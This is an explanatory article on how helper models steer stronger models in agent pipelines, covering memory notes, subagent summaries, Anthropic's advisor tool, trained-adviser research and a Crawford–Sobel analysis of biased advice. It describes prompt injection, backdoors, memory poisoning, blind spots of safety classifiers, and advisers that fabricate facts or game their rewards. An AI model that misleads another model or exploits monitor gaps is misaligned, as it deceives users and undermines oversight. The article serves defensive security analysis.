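# Security risks of helper models that advise stronger models in agent pipelines

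## How helper models advise stronger models in agent pipelines

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It reads files, runs commands or fetches web pages, and looks at each result before choosing the next step. Many agents contain more than one model. Commonly, a capable and expensive *main model* makes the decisions and takes the actions, while other models, often smaller and cheaper, search, summarize, check or advise for it. A *helper model*, or helper, is a model whose output the main model reads as advice, a summary, a report or a warning. An *advice channel* is any route by which a helper's text enters the main model's context, which is the text the main model receives as input for its next output. The *harness* is the ordinary software that passes messages, runs tools and sets permissions. Engineers use *orchestrator* for a model that delegates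 parts of a task, and *subagent* for a model that carries out one part and reports back.

The security question is how far a helper can steer the main model through its messages alone. Even a helper that cannot change a file or send a payment may influence such actions, because the main model can often take them and acts partly on what its helpers write.

### A library update, channel by channel

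Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a project to the newest version of a library. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex shows where the agent would receive text from helpers.

Advice can reach the main model before it has done anything, as a memory note. OpenAI's *Memories* describes an optional Codex feature that turns finished sessions into summary files and injects them into later sessions. Developers can pick one model to extract notes from each session and another to consolidate them, so the model that reads a note may not be the one that wrote it. If a note wrongly records that the project's tests fail under recent versions of a library, the main model starts with false information from a session the developer has probably forgotten. One setting excludes any session that used web search or outside tools from memory generation, which cuts off the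 path from a web page to a lasting note. Other harnesses inspect the stored text instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes one, Hermes, that scans every context file for signs of planted instructions and blocks the whole file if it finds a match.

Next the main model has to find out where the project uses the library. In Claude Code, it can hand this search to Explore, a read-only subagent. According to Anthropic's tool documentation, the main model sees only the subagent's final result, not its intermediate steps. It receives a list of eleven files, but no record of the directories the search skipped. Explore is not always weaker than the main model. Anthropic explains in its subagent documentation that Explore now runs on the main conversation's model, except that a session on Fable, the company's top tier, usually sends the search to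 Opus, one tier below. OpenAI's *Subagents* explicitly recommends a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, for exploration and large-file review, in parallel workers that "return distilled results to the main agent".

The library's migration guide comes next. It is a web page, which a smaller model reads for the larger one. For most pages, the main model in Claude Code never has the full text. It passes an address and a question to a built-in subagent called web-fetch, which reads the page and sends back an answer. By default, web-fetch runs on Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap tier. In setups without web-fetch, a separate model call still does the reading. Anthropic warns users that the reply can leave out anything the question did not cover. If the question is only about which functions have new names, the reply may list them all correctly but omit a changed default timeout, without any fault in the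 helper.

A plan recommends actions, whereas a search report or page summary mostly states facts. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes Claude Code's Plan agents, which research a codebase before presenting an implementation strategy. A plan to upgrade, rename the calls and delete the old compatibility layer may not state its premise that nothing still needs the layer.

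Safety warnings reach the main model by a similar route. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) replaces the human who would otherwise approve each step. It also reviews a subagent's work and final report before the main model reads the report. If the classifier flags something, the harness still delivers the report but puts a security warning at the top, according to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate probe that scans incoming tool results and places a warning beside suspect content. The absence of a warning also gives the main model some reason to trust what it reads.

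Another helper might review the update at the end. OpenAI's sample configuration for reviewing code changes has three helpers: a read-only explorer, a researcher that checks the documentation, and a reviewer that looks for correctness, security and test risks. If the reviewer reports no problems, that report may be the last thing the main model reads before it declares the work finished.

### What helpers are for

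Developers use helpers to reduce cost and to save time, since several can work at once. OpenAI writes most about a third reason, which is to keep irrelevant material out of the main model's context. Exploration notes, test logs and command output bury the important requirements, a problem OpenAI calls context pollution, and a model's performance degrades as such material accumulates. A helper reads this material separately and returns a page of findings. OpenAI notes that subagent workflows use more tokens (the units of text by which vendors bill) than comparable single-agent runs, so any savings come from the helper's lower price per token. Developers also use subagents to restrict tools, because a search agent that cannot write files cannot damage them.

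These benefits all come from the main model not reading the original material. This also creates a security problem, because the main model cannot easily notice when the helper's account of that material is false or incomplete. It could open the files or fetch the page without going through the helper, but rechecking everything would eliminate most of the cost savings and all of the benefit of a clean context.

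### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026 Anthropic released a product that reverses the usual ranking of the models. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) describes pairing a cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, as the executor with the stronger Opus as its advisor. The executor runs the whole task and calls the tools. When it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve, it consults Opus, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

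The executor requests advice with an empty tool call. Anthropic's server then gives the advisor the executor's full transcript, including tool results. The advisor has no tools, and according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, only its advice text reaches the executor, typically 400 to 700 tokens. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, the developer's program receives this text encrypted, so the developer cannot read it, although the executor can.

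Claude Code only attaches an advisor that ranks at or above the main model. Yet by default, a small model summarizes web pages and so controls which information from those pages reaches a larger main model. This difference makes sense as engineering, because the ranking rule concerns capability and summarizing requires less of it than giving strategic advice. The security case is less obvious, because a summary can change a decision as surely as a recommendation can. Outside these products, researchers have trained small models specifically to advise frontier models.

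The launch figures show how much a model with no tools can affect another model's results through text alone. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, adding an Opus advisor raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Anthropic also reports that an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score on a multilingual coding benchmark by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. The advisor's effect is harder to isolate in that comparison, because Sonnet alone ran with extended reasoning on, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with it off and with a special system prompt.

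### Why a helper without permissions can still do harm

Advice that can double an agent's score can presumably lower it too. Experimenters can isolate the effect of advice by using an adviser that can only send messages. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), the adviser sent messages to an agent and had "no other impact on the environment". Any damage in such a setup happens through the agent's own decisions.

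Permission systems do not block this route, because they check the main model's actions and not the beliefs behind them. Auto mode approves most file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier, because a developer can review them later through version control. For riskier actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the main model's tool calls, but not the tool results. Anthropic removed those results so that hostile text in a web page could not influence the classifier. As a result, the classifier cannot check where the main model got a fact. If the page summary was wrong and the main model rewrote forty function calls to match it, the edits would pass every check because they are part of the library update the user asked for.

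Bad advice can matter even if the main model doesn't follow it blindly. Anthropic says that Claude generally follows the advisor tool's guidance but adapts when its own evidence contradicts a specific claim, such as when a recommended step fails. This policy is sensible, but it protects best against errors that produce evidence. A test will crash if the helper gives the wrong name for a function, but there may be no evidence that the helper failed to mention a security setting.

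### Three ways a helper goes wrong

A helper can mislead because someone altered its weights, because someone contaminated its input, or because its training gave it an objective that differs from the user's. Only the first two require an outside attacker, who needs very different access for each.

An attacker needs access to the training data, the training process or the model file to alter a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. The altered model may have a backdoor, which is behavior that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists a benchmark covering eight backdoor strategies and an attack on individual neurons that still works after training from human feedback. If a team rents its helper from a large vendor, this kind of attack requires a breach at the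 vendor. A team that downloads an open-weight model has to trust whoever supplied the file.

Contaminating a helper's input requires much less access than changing the model itself. The attacker only needs to alter something the helper will read, such as a web page, a support ticket, or a code comment. A helper that was harmless when it was given a task can be compromised partway through by what it reads, which is why Auto mode reviews subagents when they return. The effect normally ends with the session unless it reaches stored memory. Chu describes how a hostile document from a routine search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behavior in an unrelated session weeks later. Altered instructions to the helper also count as contaminated input, because they reach it as text. A helper that an attacker has changed in any of these ways is a *compromised helper*.

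A *misaligned helper* makes mistakes that lean in one direction because of its normal training, without any attacker involved. For example, a summarizer whose training rewarded short, confident answers would tend to drop caveats for every user and every library. An ordinary weak model also makes mistakes, but they don't lean consistently in one direction. Investigators looking into a misaligned helper would find no planted text or tampered files.

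The distinction matters for defense because scanning web pages does nothing about a backdoor, and verifying a model file does nothing about a poisoned page. Chu offers a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system has zero power to detect an attack confined to another. This result depends heavily on the attack staying within one layer. A bad helper of any kind eventually writes to the main model, and a check on that message could in principle catch it.

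### False information and smuggled instructions

A helper's output can cause harm in two ways. The better known is *indirect prompt injection*, which the programmer Simon Willison describes as someone smuggling malicious instructions to an agent inside content it consumes from elsewhere. If the injection works, the main model pursues the attacker's request instead of the user's. A helper can cause this without any aim of its own, by passing on instructions it has read.

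When given misleading information, the main model still tries to carry out the user's request to update the library, but it reasons from a false premise or incomplete information. Filters that look for injected commands have little to detect, because a sentence like "Version 5 needs no configuration changes" contains no command and its only flaw may be that it is false.

Plans are supposed to contain instructions, which makes it harder to distinguish legitimate ones from suspicious ones. "Delete the compatibility layer" is legitimate advice from a planning agent but would be suspicious on a web page. The wording is the same in both cases, so the harness has to track who wrote the sentence and whether the user gave that source any authority over the task.

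### Measuring influence

A main model that follows bad advice might have made the same mistake alone, so influence means the change in its result compared with the same task without the advice. If *p*₀ is the probability that the main model takes an action without advice, and *p*₁ is the probability after it reads the helper's message, the influence toward that action is *p*₁ − *p*₀. For example, if the main model deletes the compatibility layer in two of ten runs alone, and in seven of ten after reading a plan that recommends the deletion, the influence is 0.5.

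Researchers measure an adviser's effect in different ways. Robinson and colleagues compare success rates with and without an adviser, which captures harm directly but misses advice that moves an agent from one wrong choice to another. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measure how much the decision changes, whether or not it is correct. Two models label the same text independently. One of them, the judge, then sees the other's opposing label and explanation and reconsiders. The researchers repeat each round ten times and compute an influence score from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete shift). A separate score measures backfiring, in which the judge becomes more confident in its original answer.

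Most influence scores were above 0.5 across seven open-weight models and three yes-or-no tasks. Answering consistently did not protect a judge from influence. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer every time on 99.95% of the sarcasm examples, yet its average influence score as judge on that task was 0.89. Influence depended more on which model was the judge than on which was the adviser. In pairs of different-sized models from the same family, the larger one was not systematically more persuasive, so a small model could overturn a much larger one's judgment.

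These numbers probably overstate how much a helper could influence a main model during real work. Laustsen and colleagues looked mainly at cases where the two models disagreed, and explicitly asked the judge to reconsider. A short snippet also gives a model little evidence for judging sarcasm. But Gemma was nearly as persuadable on the easier tasks, with average scores of at least 0.78, and the advisers in this experiment were only giving their honest answers.

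When the advice is a page summary, "without advice" can mean either that the main model reads the full page or that it works without the page. A summary that omits the changed timeout may look helpful compared with having no page but harmful compared with the full text. Measuring what the helper distorted therefore requires a run in which the main model does the task with the original page.

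## Small models trained to advise frontier models

The advisers that Laustsen and colleagues studied were general-purpose models giving honest advice. Researchers have also trained small models specifically to write text that improves a larger model's performance. They do this because vendors sell their most capable models, the frontier models, as services that take in text and return text, so a customer cannot adjust the weights to suit a tax office or a particular code base. But the customer can train a small open-weight model and put its advice in the larger model's context.

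### The training loop in Advisor Models

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, describe a method they call Advisor Models. They first posted it in October 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026. In several of their experiments the adviser is Qwen2.5 7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, and the main model is a cheap commercial one such as GPT-4o mini. Training repeats four steps:

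1. The adviser reads a task and writes several alternative pieces of advice, for example eight.
2. The harness puts each piece of advice into the main model's context beside the task, and the main model produces an answer for each.
3. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, the reward. For a tax calculation, the reward is 1 if the amount is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adviser's weights so that the more successful advice becomes likelier. The main model's weights do not change.

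The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each piece of advice with the others for the same task. Each piece's score is (*R* − *m*) / *s*, where *R* is the reward that followed it, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers about a tax return are right, the mean is 0.25, so the advice behind those two gets a positive score and the other six pieces get a negative score closer to zero. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the adviser learns nothing from that task.

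This training doesn't require anyone to write examples of good advice. The reward depends only on the main model's answer, so nothing in the training loop checks whether the advice is true.

In one of the paper's examples, a fictional user called Matei wants reviews exactly ten words long. The researchers tell neither model about this preference and only compute a reward from the finished review, 1 / (1 + |*L* − *P*| / *P*), where *L* is its length and *P* is the length the user prefers. A 550-word review would earn about 0.02, and a ten-word review would earn 1. When the task is to review *Frankenstein*, the adviser at first refers to "Matei's preference for detailed analysis" and recommends 500 to 600 words. After training, it refers to a preference for "concise, straightforward reviews" and recommends 8 to 10 words.

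Both messages state Matei's taste as fact, but the untrained adviser made it up. A main model with no other information about Matei cannot determine which message is accurate. In this task, its prompt also instructed it to follow the guidance, so it had little reason to reject either message.

The timing of the advice varies between tasks. For reviews, the adviser goes first. For tax returns, the main model makes an attempt, the adviser comments on it and the main model revises. The researchers chose this order partly to guard against harmful advice. For software tasks, new advice arrives after every five actions. The researchers also tried letting the main model request advice, but frontier models rarely did, so the results below describe advice that the harness inserts on a schedule. In Anthropic's advisor tool, by contrast, the executor decides when to consult the adviser.

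### Results with and without the adviser

Asawa and colleagues compared each main model working alone, with an untrained adviser, and with a trained one. These are the results for the cheaper models that took part in training:

| Task and measure | Main model | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, share correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
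| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Software issues, share resolved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Translation from Kalamang, similarity to a reference translation | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

The untrained adviser was not designed to be hostile, but it lowered tax accuracy by 12.8 percentage points. The main model had already made its own attempt in this task, so after reading the adviser's poor comments it must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. GEPA, which searches for one fixed instruction to use on every task, also scored lower on taxes (58.4%) than the main model alone.

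In the software tasks, the reward was 0 for an unresolved issue and 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40 for a resolved one, so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75. The untrained adviser aimed to save steps and did so, but the main model resolved about one-seventh fewer issues. Training on the combined reward restored the resolution rate and kept most of the step savings. Training also made the advice much shorter. For a bug in a library's statistics feature, the untrained adviser wrote a four-part plan that guessed at the repair before either model had looked at the code. The trained adviser only told the main model to search the code for "statistics".

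The researchers then gave the same advisers to frontier models without further training. In the latest version of the paper, the tax adviser raised GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%, a relative gain of 27.4%. The conference abstract of *How to Train Your Advisor* still gives an older figure, a 71% gain for GPT-5, from 31.2% to 53.6%. That older baseline is strange because GPT-5 alone did much worse than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The newer figure also calls for some caution because the test has only 25 tax returns, all from the benchmark's easiest level, so a gain of 18.4 points amounts to four or five returns.

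The software adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, or about 17%, without affecting the share of issues resolved. The abstract gives 24.6% for this model, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, GPT-5 improved only from 46.2 to 47.8 because it already had most of the information the adviser offered. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that the main model already handled well, even a specially trained adviser did not significantly improve results.

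Personalization produced the largest effects. The trained advisers brought GPT-4o mini to an average reward of 0.94 on review length, 99.6% on reading level and 0.948 on a task on presenting mathematical solutions. With GPT-5 as the main model, rewards were at least 0.85, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 without a trained adviser. The advisers also beat a prompt that listed every user's true preferences. In a version with 100 users, the main model scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with the full list and 0.85 with the adviser. Both the list and the adviser gave the main model the relevant facts, but it acted on them more reliably when a short message picked out the one that applied.

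Asawa and colleagues also tested whether an adviser trained for one task lowers performance on another. Advisers trained on review length did not lower the accuracy of GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 mini on MATH-500. This is good evidence that the main models can ignore irrelevant advice. The researchers did not test misleading advice, which is a harder case because it is on topic by design.

### Advice that works on other models

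An adviser also works on models from vendors other than that of the model it trained with. The software adviser, trained with Gemini, reduced GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1. The review-length adviser, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reward from 0.433 to 0.836. The gains are usually largest for the model the adviser trained with, because the adviser adapts its wording to that model.

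Later work confirms this with newer models. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained advisers based on Qwen3-8B for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini's score rose from 57.8% to 67.8% on BFCL-v3, a test of using software tools over several turns, and Claude's rose from 54.9% to 63.1%. When the researchers swapped the two advisers, each still beat the alternatives they tested, but not the adviser trained for that model. *RLPE* (2026) similarly reports that a 9-billion-parameter adviser, which writes a prompt after seeing ten records of the main model's work, improved models far larger than the one it trained with.

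In the BFCL-v3 test, Gemini also scored higher with advice from the trained 8-billion-parameter model (67.8%) than with advice from a second copy of Gemini (59.2%). Claude Code's rule that an adviser must rank at or above the main model is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a helper has. Advice from a capable model can also make results worse, as it did on a simulated telecom customer-service task, where the second copy's advice lowered Gemini's score from 91.5% to 83.6%.

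Agrawal and colleagues give one example in which advice led directly to a payment. A user asked an agent to book a flight within a $1,500 budget, said that any travel class would do, and named a saved card. Without an adviser, Gemini asked which class the user preferred and booked nothing. When the adviser spelled out the whole booking call, including the card identifier and "economy", Gemini made the purchase. The user had authorized this, and the benchmark counts it as a success. Still, advice from a helper with no access to the card led Gemini to make a purchase rather than ask the user a question. The example comes from a small selection of 16 tasks. Gemini passed 13 of them both with and without advice, two only with advice, and one only without it.

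### Matryoshka Pilot: plans and user summaries

*Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) had earlier used a similar arrangement. Its adviser, called a controller, is Llama-3-8B. It breaks mathematics problems into parts, plans household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, and summarizes a user's history for personalization. The researchers first train the controller to imitate a small set of guidance written by GPT-3.5. They then collect pairs of guidance for the same task, one that led the main model to succeed and one that led it to fail, and train the controller to prefer the successful one.

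With GPT-3.5 as the main model, training the controller raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 81.34% to 96.27%. Much of the improvement came from one of the six task types, where success rose from 11% to 100%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 89.6% to 93.1%.

In the personalization experiments, GPT-4o mini scored 65.5% alone on one classification task, 80.7% with summaries from an untrained controller and 82.3% with summaries from a trained one. Most of the gain came from having the user's history, and little came from training the controller. The pattern held in transfer to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 36.8% alone on another classification task, 50.5% with the untrained controller and 50.4% with the trained one. A helper that holds information the main model lacks, as a web-page summarizer does, can thus have a large effect without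 any special skill at advising.

### Guardian-as-an-Advisor: warnings as advice

Developers often place a guard model in front of a main model to block dangerous requests. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the guard advise the main model. The guard, also a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, labels each request harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. For a harmless request that might still lead to a poor answer, the explanation can point out garbled text or a question the main model cannot answer honestly. The harness passes ordinary harmless requests on unchanged. For all other requests, it adds the guard's output to the request, and the main model decides what to do.

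False alarms do less harm in this design because the main model can still answer, but the guard still has to avoid raising too many. After learning only to imitate labeled examples, it judged 97.78% of harmful requests correctly but only 68.99% of harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on a broader, more balanced mix of data then raised accuracy on harmless requests to 95.08% but lowered it on harmful ones to 85.95%, which means the guard missed about one harmful request in seven.

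Even the final version could produce mostly false warnings in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, one of the rates that Huang and colleagues use in their speed tests. The guard would correctly flag about 86 of the 100 harmful requests. If every error on the other 9,900 were a false alarm, the guard would also raise about 487 false alarms, and roughly 85% of its harm warnings would be wrong. The true share may be lower, because the measure also counts a correct label with an inconsistent explanation as an error. A main model that treated these warnings skeptically would usually be right, but it would also discount the 86 correct ones.

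Huang and colleagues had another model compare GPT-4o mini's answers with and without the guard's advice. The judge preferred the advised answer in 63.11% of cases with noisy text and 68.79% of cases about honesty. When GPT-4o acted as the guard, the judge preferred the advised answer in only 39.48% of cases with noisy text and the original in 59.08%.

All of these comparisons involve harmless requests. For harmful ones, the researchers offer a proof that having the guard warn the main model instead of blocking the request adds at most β to the risk, where β is the probability that the main model gives an unsafe answer despite the warning. They argue that β should be small but do not measure it. They also do not report how often the whole system refuses legitimate requests, the problem they set out to solve. The proof does not address the risk of a compromised guard labeling a harmful request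 harmless, because it only compares two ways of using the same guard.

### The adviser learns what its reward measures

Huang and colleagues first rewarded the guard for using the same keywords as the reference explanation. The reward quickly approached its maximum, but it didn't measure whether the guard's label and explanation agreed, and the guard learned to produce contradictory messages. For example, it labeled a request for bars that don't check identification as harmless, then explained why answering it would be harmful. The researchers replaced the keyword rule with a model that checks for this agreement.

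That failure was easy to see because the message contradicted itself, but others would be harder to notice. The software reward in Advisor Models covers whether the main model resolved the issue and how many steps it took, but not whether the fix is secure or the code is easy to maintain. An adviser that discouraged the main model from reading related code would be misaligned, yet it would lose no reward as long as the issue still counted as resolved. Asawa and colleagues do not report any behavior of this kind, but their measurements would not have revealed it.

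Choosing between finished advisers raises the same problem. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes small advisers that learn from a teacher's advice, including one for a finance agent already in production. To choose which saved version of an adviser to keep, the researchers run the main model with each version's advice and compare how much the model improves, rather than how closely the advice matches the teacher's. This makes sense if the goal is a better score, but the finance agent's evaluation then has to cover everything the operator cares about.

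### Influence without access to the weights

Asawa and colleagues compared training a model directly with training a smaller model to advise it. Their main model had 7 billion parameters and open weights, so they could also train it directly. Direct training raised its Kalamang translation score from 31.17 to 42.38. Advice from a trained 3-billion-parameter model raised the score to 38.98, about 70% of the gain from direct training, without changing the main model's weights. Keeping a model's weights secret and intact is therefore weak protection against influence through its context.

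The evidence for such influence comes from helpers meant to improve the main model's results. None of these papers tested an adviser whose goal conflicted with the user's, and none measured how often a main model rejects false advice. The losses from untrained advisers show that main models sometimes follow bad advice, but those losses were accidental. Robinson and colleagues, among others, have tested deliberately hostile advisers.

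### Advice as readable text

Advice is written in ordinary language, so people can interpret it more easily than a change to a model's weights. The researchers could see from the software adviser's messages that it had learned to recommend searching files over listing directories. The advice in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* is even easier to inspect because the adviser fills in a fixed format from a set vocabulary, with 103 possible directives in the finance setting.

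Reading the advice does not establish whether it is true. The false claim about Matei was as clear as the correct one. A reader may also miss part of what makes advice effective, because the adviser tunes its wording to a particular model. There can also be a lot to read, since Agrawal and colleagues' adviser can write a message before every response. It does learn to stay silent when advice would not help, and in one training run the share of turns without advice rose from 24% to 44%.

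In Agrawal and colleagues' system, the harness marks each message as optional and adds it to a temporary copy of the request, not to the main model's lasting history. This prevents one bad message from directly affecting later turns. But the main model's history would show the flight booking without the advice that prompted it, so the harness also has to save the advice separately if an investigator is to read it later.

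## How much a biased adviser can convey in the Crawford–Sobel model

Asawa and colleagues rewarded the advisers they trained when the main model did well at the user's task. A misaligned helper pursues a slightly different goal. Economists have long studied this kind of advice, and much of their work builds on a game from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the game, a *sender* knows a fact and advises a *receiver*, who does not know the fact but takes an action that matters to both. In a pipeline, the helper is the sender and the main model is the receiver.

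The advice in this game is *cheap talk*, which means that messages are not binding, cannot be verified and do not directly affect either side's payoff. Crawford and Sobel showed that if the two sides' aims are fairly close and the receiver understands the sender's motive, the receiver can still learn something true but vague, and the sender cannot lead it wherever it wants. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, list topics economists have since used the game to study, including the coarseness of credit ratings and the Federal Reserve's policy announcements.

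### The uniform-quadratic game

The simplest version has exact answers. The sender observes a *state*, ω, which is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It sends one message. The receiver reads the message and chooses an action, *a*. Their losses are:

- receiver: (*a* − ω)²
- sender: (*a* − ω − *b*)²

The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants it higher by *b*, the *bias*. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they want, so doubling that distance quadruples the loss.

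Suppose the main model must decide how much of a fixed testing budget to spend on a library update. The state is the share of the budget that the update needs. Spending less lets faults through, and spending more wastes money. The main model gets advice from a reviewer, a helper whose training rewarded it for catching faults but did not penalize it for time spent. If the update needs 30% of the budget and the reviewer's bias is 0.12, the reviewer's ideal spending level is 42%.

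Both sides know the whole setup, including *b*. In the version of the model in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008), everything except the state is common knowledge.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of rules, one for each side, that neither side could improve on by changing its own rule alone. The sender's rule gives a message for every state, and the receiver's rule gives an action for every message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, breaks the definition into three conditions. The sender picks the message that leads to the action it likes best. The receiver picks the best action given what it believes after reading the message. Those beliefs must match what the sender's rule implies about the state, given that message. With squared losses, the receiver's best action is the average of the states in which the sender would have sent that message.

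### Why full honesty breaks down

Suppose the reviewer always reported the true figure and the main model always acted on it. When the update needs 0.30, 0.42 is better for the reviewer's objective, and the reviewer can get it by reporting 0.42. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. The main model might learn to subtract 0.12 from every report, but the reviewer would then report 0.54. Each correction gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate more, so no fixed correction ends the process.

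If the sender always reported ω + *b*, the receiver could subtract *b* and recover ω. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models in the sender's role mostly report ω + *b*. This is not an equilibrium, because the sender could do better against a receiver that subtracts *b* by adding more than *b*.

This argument relies on the sender being able to shade the truth by a small amount. Wolitzky gives an example with four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believes every report, a sender in state 0 does better by claiming ¼, because the receiver's action then misses the sender's target by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, telling the truth would bring the action closer to the target than the lie would, so the sender would report honestly. For any fixed bias, though, a fine enough grid of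 states would make lying worthwhile again. A slightly biased helper may therefore have no reason to lie about whether a test passed, which has two possible answers, but good reason to shade an estimate of how serious a fault is.

### Deriving the intervals

The sender can choose only among the actions that the receiver takes in response to its messages. Suppose there are two such actions, a low one and a high one. The sender prefers whichever is closer to ω + *b*, so as the state rises, its preference switches once, from the low action to the high one. It sends one message in all states below the switching point and the other in all states above it. With more than two actions, the same reasoning applies to each neighboring pair. So the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. The wording of a message makes no difference as long as the receiver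 knows which interval it stands for.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's position at a boundary, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues give the steps. Let *x* < *y* < *z* be three neighboring boundaries. A receiver that learns the state is between *x* and *y* chooses the midpoint, (*x* + *y*)/2. If it learns that the state is between *y* and *z*, it chooses (*y* + *z*)/2. A sender whose state is exactly *y* must be indifferent between these two actions. If it preferred one of them, senders just across the boundary would prefer it too, and the boundary would move. Its own target, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

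*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4

Rearranging gives:

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint by half as much and the point halfway between the two actions by a quarter as much, so the upper interval has to grow by 4*b* to raise that halfway point by *b*.

An upward bias makes high reports vaguer than low ones. A reviewer biased toward more testing has an incentive to report that an update needs a lot, so the main model can learn little from that report. If the same reviewer reports that an update needs very little testing, the report goes against its bias, and the main model can infer a narrower range for the amount needed.

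The intervals must also add up to 1. If there are *N* of them and the first has length *ℓ*, then:

*Nℓ* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1

so *ℓ* = (1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*. The first interval needs a positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is below 1. Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three require a bias below 1/12, and four require a bias below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more only one interval is left, covering every state, and the message conveys nothing.

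Crawford and Sobel proved the interval result for a much wider class of preferences. Their theorem is correct, but their proof that the equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*. The uniform-quadratic case does not depend on the correction, because each equilibrium can be constructed directly from the formula for *ℓ*.

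There is also an uninformative equilibrium, called *babbling*, at every level of bias, even zero. The sender's messages have no connection to the state, so the receiver is right to ignore them, and the sender therefore gains nothing by making them informative. The receiver always chooses 0.5, and its expected loss is 1/12 (about 0.0833), the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

### A bias of 0.12 in full

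With *b* = 0.12, at most two intervals are possible, because 2 × 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.48 is below 1, while the value for three intervals, 2 × 0.12 × 3 × 2 = 1.44, is above it.

The second interval is longer than the first by 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, so the first has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.74. In the example, the reviewer reports whether the update needs less or more than 26% of the budget. The main model spends 13% of the budget in the first case and 63% in the second.

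If an update needs exactly 0.26, the boundary value, the reviewer's ideal action is 0.38. That is 0.25 above the low action and 0.25 below the high one, so the reviewer is indifferent between them. If the update needs 0.20, the reviewer's ideal is 0.32. The low action misses that by 0.19 and the high action by 0.31, so the reviewer truthfully sends the low message. It would prefer that the main model spend 32% rather than 13%, but no message produces that result. If the update needs 0.30, the reviewer's ideal is 0.42, which is closer to the high action, so it sends the high message, which is also true.

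Inside an interval, the receiver's expected squared error is the length squared divided by 12. Weighting each interval by its probability, which equals its length, gives the total:

(0.26³ + 0.74³)/12 = 0.0352

Without advice, the main model's mean squared error is 0.0833. This reviewer's advice reduces it by about 58%, which lowers the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.29 to 0.19.

### The loss at other levels of bias

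The general formula for the receiver's loss with *N* intervals is:

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

The first term is the receiver's loss if all *N* intervals had the same length. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths, because lengthening one interval adds more loss than shortening another removes. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through an example with a bias of 0.10, where the two intervals meet at 0.3 and the receiver loses 37/1200, or about 0.0308, which matches the formula.

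The table uses the four positive levels of bias in *Truthful AI Advisors*, with the largest possible number of intervals at each.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | Shortest and longest interval | Receiver's loss | Uncertainty removed | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 and 0.263 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 and 0.490 | 0.0132 | 84% | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 and 0.653 | 0.0263 | 68% | 0.0327 |
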